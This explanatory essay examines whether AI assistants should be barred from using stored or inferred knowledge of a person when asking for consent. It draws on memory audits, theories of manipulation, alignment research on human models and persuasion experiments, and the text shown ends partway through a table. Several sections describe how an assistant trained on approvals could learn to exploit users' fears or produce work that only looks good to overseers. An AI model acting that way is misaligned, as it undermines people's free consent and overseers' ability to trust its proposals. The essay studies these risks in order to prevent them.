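# Barring an AI from using its model of a person when it asks for consent

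## What does it mean to ask for consent without using what is known about the person?

AI assistants now sort mail, book travel and fill in forms for people. Some of these actions require the person's consent, a free and informed agreement that permits the assistant to do something it otherwise may not do. The assistant usually writes the message asking for consent, called a consent request, and it may have a great deal of information about the person while writing it. Under one proposed safeguard, whatever writes the request would have no access to the person's conversational history or to their profile, meaning stored information such as demographics, saved memories or summaries of earlier chats. A request written this way is a blind request.

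The safeguard is aimed at tailoring, also called personalization, which means using the user model to choose the content, wording, timing or recipient of a message. The user model is everything the system represents about a person. It includes the profile, which the person can open and correct, as well as guesses that are not recorded in any file and exist only in the neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The person has no page where they can view these guesses.

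Most tailoring is what people like about these products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its account of the memory system it launched for ChatGPT in June 2026, describes an underwater photographer who asks what flash equipment to buy and gets a list that fits the camera they already own. The proposal would not change that answer, because it applies only when the assistant asks the person for consent.

### One request, written twice

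Suppose an assistant manages a person's email and needs permission to read their bank statements. Its records from earlier chats show that the person recently divorced and is anxious about money.

This is close to what existing products do. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets some US subscribers link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. It also keeps "financial memories", such as a loan the user owes to their parents or rent they split with a partner.

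Here are two ways to ask.

| Tailored request | Blind request |
|---|---|
| Money has weighed on you since the divorce, and you've told me that not knowing where you stand is the worst of it. I can take that off your shoulders tonight. Let me read the last 12 months of your checking-account statements, and I'll match payments to the bills in your inbox and list any that are overdue. I would have access for 30 days. The statements show where you shop and whom you pay, and the company would keep copies until you delete them. If you say no, your email will work as before. If you say yes, you can withdraw later in Settings. | I am asking for permission to read the last 12 months of your checking-account statements. I would match payments to the bills in your inbox and list any that are overdue. I would have access for 30 days. The statements show where you shop and whom you pay, and the company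 would keep copies until you delete them. If you say no, your email will work as before. If you say yes, you can withdraw later in Settings. |

Both versions have the same core, the action description, which covers what the assistant will do, with which data, for how long, at what risk, and how the person can refuse or withdraw. The tailored version can be entirely true, and a careful reader would learn everything from it that is in the blind version. But it also adds an appeal to this person's trouble, an offer of relief, and the word "tonight", though the task doesn't have to be done tonight.

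A blind request can still leave out the risk or make it hard to see how to refuse, so much depends on how it describes the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that their decisions about permissions depend on scope, risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether the action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The request may also need to explain what withdrawing consent would do, not only where in Settings to do it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when someone revokes consent partway through a job, other agents may carry on as if it still held, and outside recipients may already have stored the data. If the assistant in the example passed statements to another service, an honest description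 would say that withdrawing consent stops further reading but may not bring back the statements already sent.

The blind version still has to mention facts about the person, such as a checking account and bills in an inbox, because nobody can consent to the reading of unspecified data from an unspecified place. So the rule must allow personal facts in the request, but it can require that they appear only because the action involves them.

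The other complication is timing, since tailoring includes choosing when to ask. If the assistant sent the right-hand text, word for word, at eleven at night, an hour after a letter arrived from the divorce lawyer, the request would be tailored even though its wording is plain.

### Three sources of information and three degrees of the rule

A model can draw on personal information from the stored profile, from the current conversation, and from its own inferences.

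The profile is stored outside the model. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) describes this kind of memory as information in external files rather than embedded in the model itself. Software places the relevant pieces in the model's context, which *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025) defines as the information a model can process and refer to when it responds. What the person types in the current conversation enters the same context. If they wrote ten minutes ago that their ex always did the accounts, the context includes information about the divorce whether or not any saved memory records it.

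An AI can infer things a person never told it. Someone who asks twice in a week what happens after a missed card payment may be worried about money, even if they never say so. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system built to infer users' motivations from their everyday interactions, and it names surveillance and persuasion as a clear risk of the technology. Ordinary language models also make such guesses, without being specially built to do so.

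How strict the rule is depends on how many of these sources it closes.

In its weakest form, the rule withholds only the profile. ChatGPT already has a similar setting. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" does not use existing memories, custom instructions or plugins, apart from limited safety uses in rare high-risk situations. However, the user has to choose this setting before the chat begins, and it covers the whole chat, whereas the rule would apply to a single message inside an otherwise personalized service. For the person with the bank statements, this form of the rule would withhold what they said about the divorce last month but not their remark from ten minutes ago.

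A stricter form, called a "blind request" here, also withholds the conversation. A different system, or a fresh copy of the model that has been chatting with the person, would write the request from the action description alone. But if the chatting model writes the action description, it still chooses which facts to include and which come first. It might describe the job as finding overdue bills, when "list all payments" would be just as accurate, because it has learned that overdue bills frighten this person.

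The strictest form also bars the writer of the request from receiving guesses about the person or forming new ones. This is far harder to turn into an engineering requirement, because even a bare description of the action supports guesses. Anyone asked to match bank payments to invoices from a family-law firm, for example, would suspect a divorce. Access controls would not prevent that inference, because they only restrict which files the writer can open.

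### How much assistants now hold

Until recently, most of this would have been hypothetical, because chatbots began each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI dates ChatGPT's first memory feature to April 2024. According to Ireri, Google added memory to Gemini in February 2025, xAI followed in April, and Anthropic's models could recall past conversations by August. ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail.

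*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a man whose situation is uncomfortably close to the example. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. It later brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a day at work. He noticed because the chatbot mentioned it, but in the same article Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about influence that nobody can see. The article gives the example of a chatbot that steers someone towards better-paid jobs because of an old remark about money stress, without saying so.

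Anecdotes like this cannot show what a typical profile contains. The best starting point for that is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a 2026 ACM Web Conference paper by Dash, Das and colleagues. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories through their right of access under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and then donated them. The exports record each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory, along with the user message just before it. Sixty-five of the 80 users had memory entries, 2,050 in total.

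The researchers searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, about 4%. ChatGPT appears to have created the other 96% on its own initiative, though the keyword search would have missed requests worded in unusual ways. OpenAI's policy permitted ChatGPT to save details it judged useful without being asked.

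The contents of the entries matter more here than their number. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each entry, and two of them checked a sample by hand, agreeing with its labels 93% of the time on average. GPT-4o labelled 52% of entries as having psychological content. One recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. Another noted that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and a third that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money constraints and limited access to doctors. Such notes would be very useful to a writer looking for the sentence most likely to move these people. However, nearly three quarters of the psychological entries fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences along with hopes and life goals, so many of them may be quite mundane.

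The same study shows that the profile mixes stated facts with inferences. When GPT-4o compared entries with the user's full history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the poor ratings arose because GPT-4o did not have access to files the user had uploaded. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the profile stored the harmless guess that the user likes Nirvana as a fact.

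The conversations also contain more about the users than ChatGPT saved. Dash and colleagues used open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing and ran them on the users' queries generally, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with psychological content rose from 52% to 55–59%, and the share with sensitive personal information rose from 28% to roughly 32–35%. An AI denied the profile but not the conversation would therefore still have plenty of information about the person.

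Eighty paid volunteers are a small sample, but a larger audit supports the main point. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found that 95.36% of entries followed no command from the user. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, apparently used the same donations and writes that the system creates these memories "without a clear moment of consent". So most of the notes that could shape a consent request were made without asking the person.

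Both audits describe a system that OpenAI has since rebuilt. OpenAI says the old saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, though this does not fit well with what the auditors found. The version launched in June 2026 uses a background process that reads across many conversations and keeps revising what it has gathered, so the audits' percentages can't be assumed to apply to it. If anything, the new profile is harder to inspect from outside, because the summary users see may leave out details that the memory can draw on, and the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. Withholding a profile requires knowing what it includes, which was easier when it was a list of lines in an export.

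### What the proposal turns on

The gain from tailoring measures how much tailoring adds to persuasion. It is the rise in the rate of agreement when each person gets the wording that works best on them instead of everyone getting the single best wording. Suppose an assistant sends the bank request to 100 people, 50 of whom are anxious about money. If everyone gets a soothing version, 35 of the anxious people and 20 of the others agree, 55 in all. If everyone gets a businesslike version, 25 of the anxious people and 35 of the others agree, 60 in all. If each group gets the version that suits it better, 70 agree. The gain is 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points (pp).

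Blindness can remove only those 10 points. The 60 would remain, including anyone whom the businesslike wording had unfairly pushed. Ireri expects personalized AI to become more influential as users volunteer more about themselves, but this is a forecast, since the experiments behind it gave the models little information. Asking users how a message struck them can't settle whether it swayed them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalization in AI-assisted decisions, warns against treating people's trust in a system, or liking for it, as a sign of whether it changed their decisions.

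It is also unclear whether anyone can withhold the information. If a model can infer most of a person's profile from a few lines of chat or from the action description, denying it access to the stored profile achieves little. It could even make things worse, because people who believe the request was written without knowledge of them may be less cautious.

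## Why might an AI's knowledge of a person undermine that person's consent?

Consent changes what others may do. Once the person in the bank example says yes, the assistant can read their statements without prying. Philosophers and medical ethicists usually set three conditions for consent to have this effect. The person must have the relevant information and understand it. They must be competent to decide, which a small child or someone under heavy sedation is not. They must also decide voluntarily, without someone else controlling the choice.

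The tailored bank request meets the information condition because it includes the whole action description. The person is probably competent to decide too, although someone frightened about money may weigh things worse late at night than in the morning. The remaining condition is voluntariness. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that however well informed the user is, "it cannot be consent if the decision was not truly theirs". The paper is concerned with hidden influence, where people believe they are acting on their own motives when a machine has prompted them.

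If every outside influence on a choice undermined consent, most consent would be void, because nearly every choice is shaped by such influences, including ones as small as the order of the boxes on a form. The argument therefore requires a way to distinguish the influences that undermine consent from those that don't. Much of the writing on AI and consent uses the idea of manipulation to try to draw that distinction.

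### When influence becomes manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which later writers on AI often cite, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In its terms, persuasion appeals openly to someone's power to decide, while coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation is hidden influence that works through a person's cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. It doesn't require a false belief, so a request can manipulate someone even if every sentence in it is true. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), argues that the deeper harm is to autonomy, beyond any money the person loses.

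One of their cases is Uber, which wants drivers to stay on the road. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure could be accurate, but the message used the driver's own earnings to exploit most people's preoccupation with reaching goals. Another message told drivers that demand was very high in their area, which requires no information about the driver except a location. A rule against using profiles would have stopped the earnings message but not the one about demand.

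In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could work out from posts and activity when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed" or "useless", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the tools were not for targeting ads. If the newspaper was right, an advertiser could have exploited a teenager's low mood by choosing when to show an ad, without changing its wording.

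The tailored bank request mentions the divorce in its first sentence, so the person can see that the assistant is using it. If manipulation has to be hidden, a request that never mentioned the divorce but adopted a soothing tone because of it would, oddly, count as more manipulative, because the tailoring would be harder to notice. In both versions, the person can't see how the system chose the words or what it would have written to someone else.

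The philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to that requirement, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They also take up a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between influence that bypasses reason, which the person doesn't notice, and influence that counters reason by stirring an emotion the person is aware of. "I can take that off your shoulders tonight" could be the second kind. The person knows they are anxious but may still agree because of it.

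Intent is another point of disagreement, and it matters more for machines than for people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that definitions of manipulation vary in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and it focuses on systems that manipulate without their designers intending it. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition. They call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to sway people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Their definition is easier to apply to a language model because nobody has to establish what the model intended.

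None of these accounts gives a threshold for how much manipulation invalidates consent. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite sound evidence about exercise and also shame the client about their body. They follow the philosopher Robert Noggle in treating manipulation as a wrong in itself that other considerations can outweigh. Slightly manipulated consent might therefore still count as consent, though of a worse kind, and any rule has to work without a clear threshold.

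### The friend who knows how to put things

People who know us well tailor nearly everything they say to us. Suppose Ana panics at long documents, and a friend reads her tenancy agreement first and explains the two clauses that matter. Hardly anyone would say the friend is manipulating Ana, so tailoring does not seem manipulative in itself.

El-Sayed and colleagues agree. They distinguish the harm done by a method of persuasion from the harm done by its result, and they find "little inherent process harm in personalisation". Giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is ordinary rational persuasion. They add that an argument doesn't count as rational persuasion if the listener can't follow its language or jargon, so treating people as reasoners involves fitting the message to them to some extent. But they warn that personalization makes manipulation more effective, since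 fearmongering works better on someone who is prone to anxiety. The judgment therefore depends on what the knowledge is used for, and Ana's friend uses it to help her understand her lease.

The comparison looks different when the friend wants something. Say he wants to borrow Ana's car, knows she hates feeling indebted, and opens by recalling the night he drove her to hospital. Everything he says is true, and Ana knows he remembers it. She might still resent it, with good reason. People tend to allow a friend much more latitude when he is explaining something than when he is asking for something.

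When an AI assistant asks for consent, the person may benefit from saying yes, but so may the company behind the assistant, which gets data, access and more use of its product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a worrying case in which an assistant subverts the user's reasoning in a way they can't see, and the likely results favour the AI, its designers or a third party. Its example is a fitness assistant that developers train to maximise engagement and that plays on users' worries about their bodies.

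Ana can also ask her friend why he brought up the hospital, and watch his face while he answers. She chose to tell him most of what he knows about her, whereas in the audits by Dash and colleagues and by Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT wrote nearly all the memory entries without being asked. Her friend asks for the car perhaps twice a year, while a company can send a request to millions of people and learn which wording works on which kind of person.

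The example of the friend therefore shows that tailoring isn't always manipulation. Someone who favours blind requests can still make the more modest argument that, when the asker wants a yes and the person can't see how it chose its words, withholding the knowledge from the asker is safer than trusting it to use that knowledge well. How convincing this is depends mostly on what happens as a system gets better at obtaining a yes.

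### Optimizing for a yes

An AI can end up using its knowledge of a person to get their consent even if nobody decided to exploit anyone. A company might try several wordings and keep whichever gets the most permissions, or developers might reward an assistant for finishing tasks, many of which can't go ahead until the person agrees. Both processes favour wordings that get a yes, and if the system has a user model, they favour the wording that gets a yes from that particular person.

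*Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that persuasion is unusually easy to train for because feedback is cheap. It estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. A weakness of this method, according to the essay, is that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe or do later. This matters less when a system is trained to get permission, because the click on "Allow" is itself the goal and the software records it.

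The essay also finds mixed evidence that existing persuasion techniques work, and it argues that evolution should have left people with few weaknesses that a party they don't trust could easily exploit. That argument is reasonable for strangers but less reassuring for an assistant someone has relied on every day for a year. The essay itself predicts more influence from AI companions and assistants than from short encounters.

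The gain from tailoring has a simple formula. Write u for a person, r for a wording, and p(yes | r, u) for the chance that this person agrees when the request uses this wording. Then:

Gain = E_u[max_r p(yes | r, u)] − max_r E_u[p(yes | r, u)]

Here E_u means the average over people, and max_r means picking the wording with the highest value. The first term is the average value when each person gets the wording that scores highest for them, and the second is the highest average value that a single wording can achieve. The gain can't be negative, because a system allowed to choose separately for each person could still choose the same wording for everyone.

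Suppose people fall into two equal groups that react in opposite ways:

| | Urgent wording | Reassuring wording | Best wording for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 70% agree | 30% agree | 70% agree |
| The other half | 30% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree |
| Everyone | 50% agree | 50% agree | 70% agree |

The best single wording gets consent from 50% of people, and tailoring raises that to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If nine people in ten belonged to the first group, the urgent wording alone would get 66%, and tailoring would add only 4 points. Tailoring adds the most when people respond to different wordings and neither group is small.

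If one wording is best for everyone, the gain is zero, even if people differ greatly. Suppose anxious people agree 80% of the time to the urgent wording and 60% to the reassuring one, while calm people agree 40% and 20% of the time. The urgent wording gets more agreement in both groups, so knowing who is anxious doesn't help the system choose its wording. It might help the system choose when to ask, but the gain includes that only if r stands for both the wording and the time of sending.

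The formula also assumes perfect knowledge of each person, so it gives an upper limit. If the system in the table identifies someone's group correctly 80% of the time, it gets 62% agreement (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%), a gain of 12 pp. At 50% accuracy, the gain is zero. The system also needs information about how each group reacts. Facts about someone's divorce don't help if it hasn't learned what divorced people respond to. Experiments are needed to find out how close real models come to the limit.

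### What the rate of agreement leaves out

Tailoring can raise the rate of agreement from 50% to 70% whether or not it harms anyone. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in the table would want the assistant to read their statements if they thought it over calmly with all the facts. Of these, 50 agree to the single wording, but it puts the other 20 off. Tailoring brings in those 20, and everyone gets what they want. Now suppose only 50 would want it on reflection, and they are the same 50 who agree to the single wording. In that case, tailoring gets another 20 people to permit something they would refuse if they thought it over calmly.

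The harm is that a person agrees to something they would not agree to on reflection. Software can't log this, and asking people won't reliably reveal it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, describes how warmth, framing and gentle repetition can pressure people while coming across as care. Someone influenced this way may be quite satisfied with the arrangement. The framework concludes that consent on the surface is no evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem. If that is right, adding "we used your profile to write this message" to a tailored request wouldn't help much.

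A system that learns from how often people agree is rewarded equally in both of the imagined cases. Its training doesn't favor the version that helps people get what they want, and if exploiting someone's fears gets agreement more often than explaining does, the system will learn to exploit them.

### Keeping models of people out of AI systems

Researchers in AI alignment, which is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, came to a similar worry from another direction. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged the field to put more work into powerful systems that don't model people at all. (Kumar was at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley.)

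Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine an AI that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers first test the AI on an invented city and review its design. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has a model of what engineers approve of, the design may be good or may only look good, and the engineers can't easily tell which, because they are checking it with the same judgement the AI has modelled. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a score shows what a student knows if they learned the material, but mostly shows skill at passing exams if they drilled past papers.

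When an assistant asks a person to approve a proposal, their yes is supposed to be evidence that the proposal suits them. Suppose the person would, on reflection, endorse half of the assistant's proposals. With plain requests, they approve 80% of these good proposals and 30% of the others. Out of 100 proposals they approve 55, of which 40, or 73%, are good. If the assistant uses its model of the person to tailor its requests, and the approval rates rise to 90% and 70%, they approve 80 proposals, of which only 45, or 56%, are good. Their approval is then weaker evidence that a proposal suits them. But if tailoring raised approval of the good proposals to 90% and left the others at 30%, 75% of approved proposals would be good. The argument for barring the assistant from using its model depends on tailoring raising approval of bad proposals proportionally more than approval of good ones. This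 is plausible for a system that learns from approvals, but it isn't guaranteed.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that removing human models solves only part of the problem. Engineers who reject strange designs and adjust the system until it produces something they like are also unintentionally selecting for designs that fool them. A company does the same when it tests 50 wordings written without a model of its users and keeps the most successful one, because it is selecting for wording that fools those users. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be weaker because it happens less often than optimization inside the system.

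Their other main reason is that a system that models people is similar in design to one that manipulates them, so a bug could turn one into the other. A program that knows nothing about human fears is unlikely to exploit them by mistake. But they also list several difficulties, one of which is that even abstract tasks reveal some information about the people who set them. A consent request reveals more, as the invoices from the family-law firm showed.

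Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a less absolute version of the idea. Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of his work, describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but is allowed to model human minds only with a restricted class of models. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. One hoped-for benefit is that such an AI would be less able to manipulate its users.

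For consent requests, letting the AI use a restricted model of the reader is more realistic than letting it use none. The writer of a request has to assume something about the reader, such as that they have probably never heard of an access token. A behaviourist version of the rule would let the writer assume only that the reader is an ordinary adult who reads English.

### Removing the incentive and leaving the information

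In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) discourage an AI agent from misusing information by changing what it gets credit for, while still letting it see everything. Their concern is "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that is easy to damage on purpose and for which the right goal is hard to write down, such as a person's political beliefs. A person's willingness to give permission also seems to be delicate state.

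Ordinarily, developers train an agent to choose the action that brings the highest return, by whatever route. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. If a is the agent's action, d is some harmless default action, and Z(d) is the value the delicate state would have had under the default, then the agent maximizes

U(a, Z(d))

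which is the return from doing a in a world where the delicate state is just as the default would have left it.

In one illustration, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short route as if the person were still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The agent therefore tracks where the person is and responds to it, but has no incentive to move them.

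When the assistant asks for consent, the default action would be a plain request. Suppose 50% of people agree to the plain request and 70% to a tailored one. Training would credit the assistant as if 50% had agreed in both cases, so it would not be rewarded for finding a person's weaknesses. The assistant would also have no reason to look for a manipulative wording that works on everybody, which blinding it to its model of the person can't prevent. The drawback is that a clearer explanation also works by changing people's willingness, so it would not be rewarded either.

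Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because seeing any article changes a user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable, meaning that harm can occur without any incentive to cause it, and they say their method is safe only where the delicate state is stable.

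Chat assistants could well be unstable in this sense. A model that has learned to be warm towards people it knows might mention the divorce in a permission request because that is how it usually talks. Removing the reward for a yes wouldn't prevent this, but withholding information about the divorce would. The two methods address different failures, so a cautious designer might want both.

The method also depends on knowing what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects span more than one step, establishing this takes further assumptions as well as experiments. A single permission request is close to the one-step case, because a company could send the plain version to a random share of users and count how many agree. It is much harder to know what someone would have agreed to if the assistant hadn't spent six months earning their trust.

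### Does avoiding human models give up oversight?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant about where to put effort. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of their debate, which Shah summarised in a comment. He accepted that an AI which never learned much about people is further from manipulating them. His main counterargument was that keeping an AI from learning about people rules out having people oversee how it thinks. If overseers reward a system for its reasoning as well as its answers, it will learn what they approve of, and so learn about people. Developers who want to avoid that have to judge the system by results alone, and its reasoning could then be very strange. Shah thought oversight could make AI much safer, and that a plan with little human modelling was unlikely to succeed.

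Garrabrant replied that it might be feasible for an inspector to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He was far more pessimistic about distinguishing an AI that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would at least give the inspector a clear line. Shah was more hopeful about the second distinction, though he agreed that it gets harder to draw the closer a task is to manipulation.

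Shah's objection mostly doesn't apply to a rule that covers only consent requests. Developers could still train the model on human feedback, reward good reasoning and inspect it closely. None of this requires telling the model that a particular user is recently divorced, because the approval it learns about in training is that of the developers' overseers. Asking someone for permission also has more in common with sales than with physics or engineering. Shah himself saw some value in steering AI towards those two fields and away from work such as sales and marketing, which requires a lot of human modelling.

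But the narrow rule also gives up the clear line that Garrabrant wanted. A model that writes readable English has learned a great deal about people in general, so an inspector would have to check that it isn't thinking about this person in particular. That is a much finer distinction than whether it is thinking about people at all.

Shah's point does apply in one respect. Someone deciding whether to grant permission is also overseeing the AI in a small way, and can do that well only if they understand what it proposes. If a request written for an ordinary adult is too dense for a particular reader, and the assistant may not use what it knows about them to simplify it, that reader is less able to oversee the assistant.

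## Does personal information make a language model more persuasive?

The case for blind requests depends partly on how much more persuasive a language model is when it tailors its writing to the reader. Researchers can estimate this by having the same model write for two groups of people and giving it facts about the readers in only one of them. Some of the most quoted figures come from a different comparison. Most of the experiments measure changes of opinion or ratings of advertisements, and none of those below measures whether someone gives an assistant permission.

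### Advertisements written for a personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write ads and political appeals for particular kinds of people, then tested the messages on 1,788 participants across seven small studies. Most of the tailoring used the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The prompts were very short. One asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone reserved and quiet.

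In the first study, 120 people compared such pairs and chose the ad they found more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a later study, people judged one ad at a time and said what they would pay for the phone. Those one standard deviation higher in extraversion (roughly the gap between an average person and a noticeably outgoing one) would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert's ad. But when each participant saw only one iPhone ad, the effect on price was too small to distinguish from chance.

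These results show that a well-fitting ad persuades better than a badly fitting one. A blind request would be more like an ad written for nobody in particular, and only the last study includes one. Matz and colleagues invited back people whose personality scores they already had, and 297 passed the attention checks. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both aimed at that person's most pronounced trait, and everyone also saw a generic ad for each product. In a comparison of the first ad each person saw, people shown the tailored Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people shown the generic one, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For the sneakers, neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance.

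Even the Rome result doesn't quite measure the gain from tailoring. The formula for the gain compares tailored wording with the best single wording, but Matz and colleagues picked each generic ad at random from five that ChatGPT had written from a one-line prompt. A travel company would test all five and use the one that worked best. The tailored ads printed as examples in the paper are longer than the generic one, which ends in a string of hashtags. Participants also didn't have to pay for a trip.

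In one of the earlier studies, researchers told some of the 471 participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that it had written the ads and targeted them at different personalities. Neither notice measurably weakened the preference for the matching ad. This modestly supports the earlier suspicion that disclosure can't substitute for barring the AI from using its model of the person.

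### The baseline behind the 81.2%

The figure cited most often on this question comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The prompt told GPT-4 to use them "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

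With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1, and raising those odds by 81.2% makes it a 64.4% chance. The paper's other main figure is also 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 with the six facts was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties.

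However, the baseline is a debate between two humans, neither of whom had been given any facts about the other. So the 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. The full results, each against that same baseline, are:

| Opponent | Had the six facts? | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
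| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, there may have been no effect.

Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with the facts (1.812) by the odds for GPT-4 without them (1.219) isolates the effect of tailoring, a rise of about 49%. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, puts the rise at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the facts made no difference, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. A calculation error had led the original paper to report a P value of 0.04 and call the difference significant. Salvi and colleagues now write that this comparison can't conclusively establish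 an advantage for personalization.

With a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.04, the result is no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the evidence is only slightly weaker. It was already thin because only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The best estimate is still a sizeable effect, enough to turn an even chance into about 60%, but the data are nearly as consistent with no effect as with a doubling of the odds.

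Several later works attribute the 81.2% to personal information alone. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, write that language models were about 80% more persuasive when given their opponent's demographics. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* gives the 81.2% without its baseline. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the baseline correctly in their introduction, but then treat the figure as the effect of personalization when they calculate how many participants their experiment needs. They convert 81.2% to a standardized effect of 0.33. The corrected 48.7% would give about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect. Ireri also wrote that access to personal information significantly increased agreement, though that claim was still in the original paper in 2025.

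Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between the debate arguments GPT-4 made with and without personal information. They suspect that GPT-4 used the information to choose which issues to raise. If the persuasive effect is real, this matters for consent requests, because an assistant could likewise choose which true facts about an action to put first, and a reviewer who looked only at the tone would miss it.

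### Plain messages that did as well

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) directly compared messages written with and without personal information. For some participants, a web application put what they had reported about themselves into GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 wrote them a tailored message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Other participants got an untailored message, a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or no persuasive message. The figures below are shifts in opinion, in percentage points, relative to this last group.

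| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
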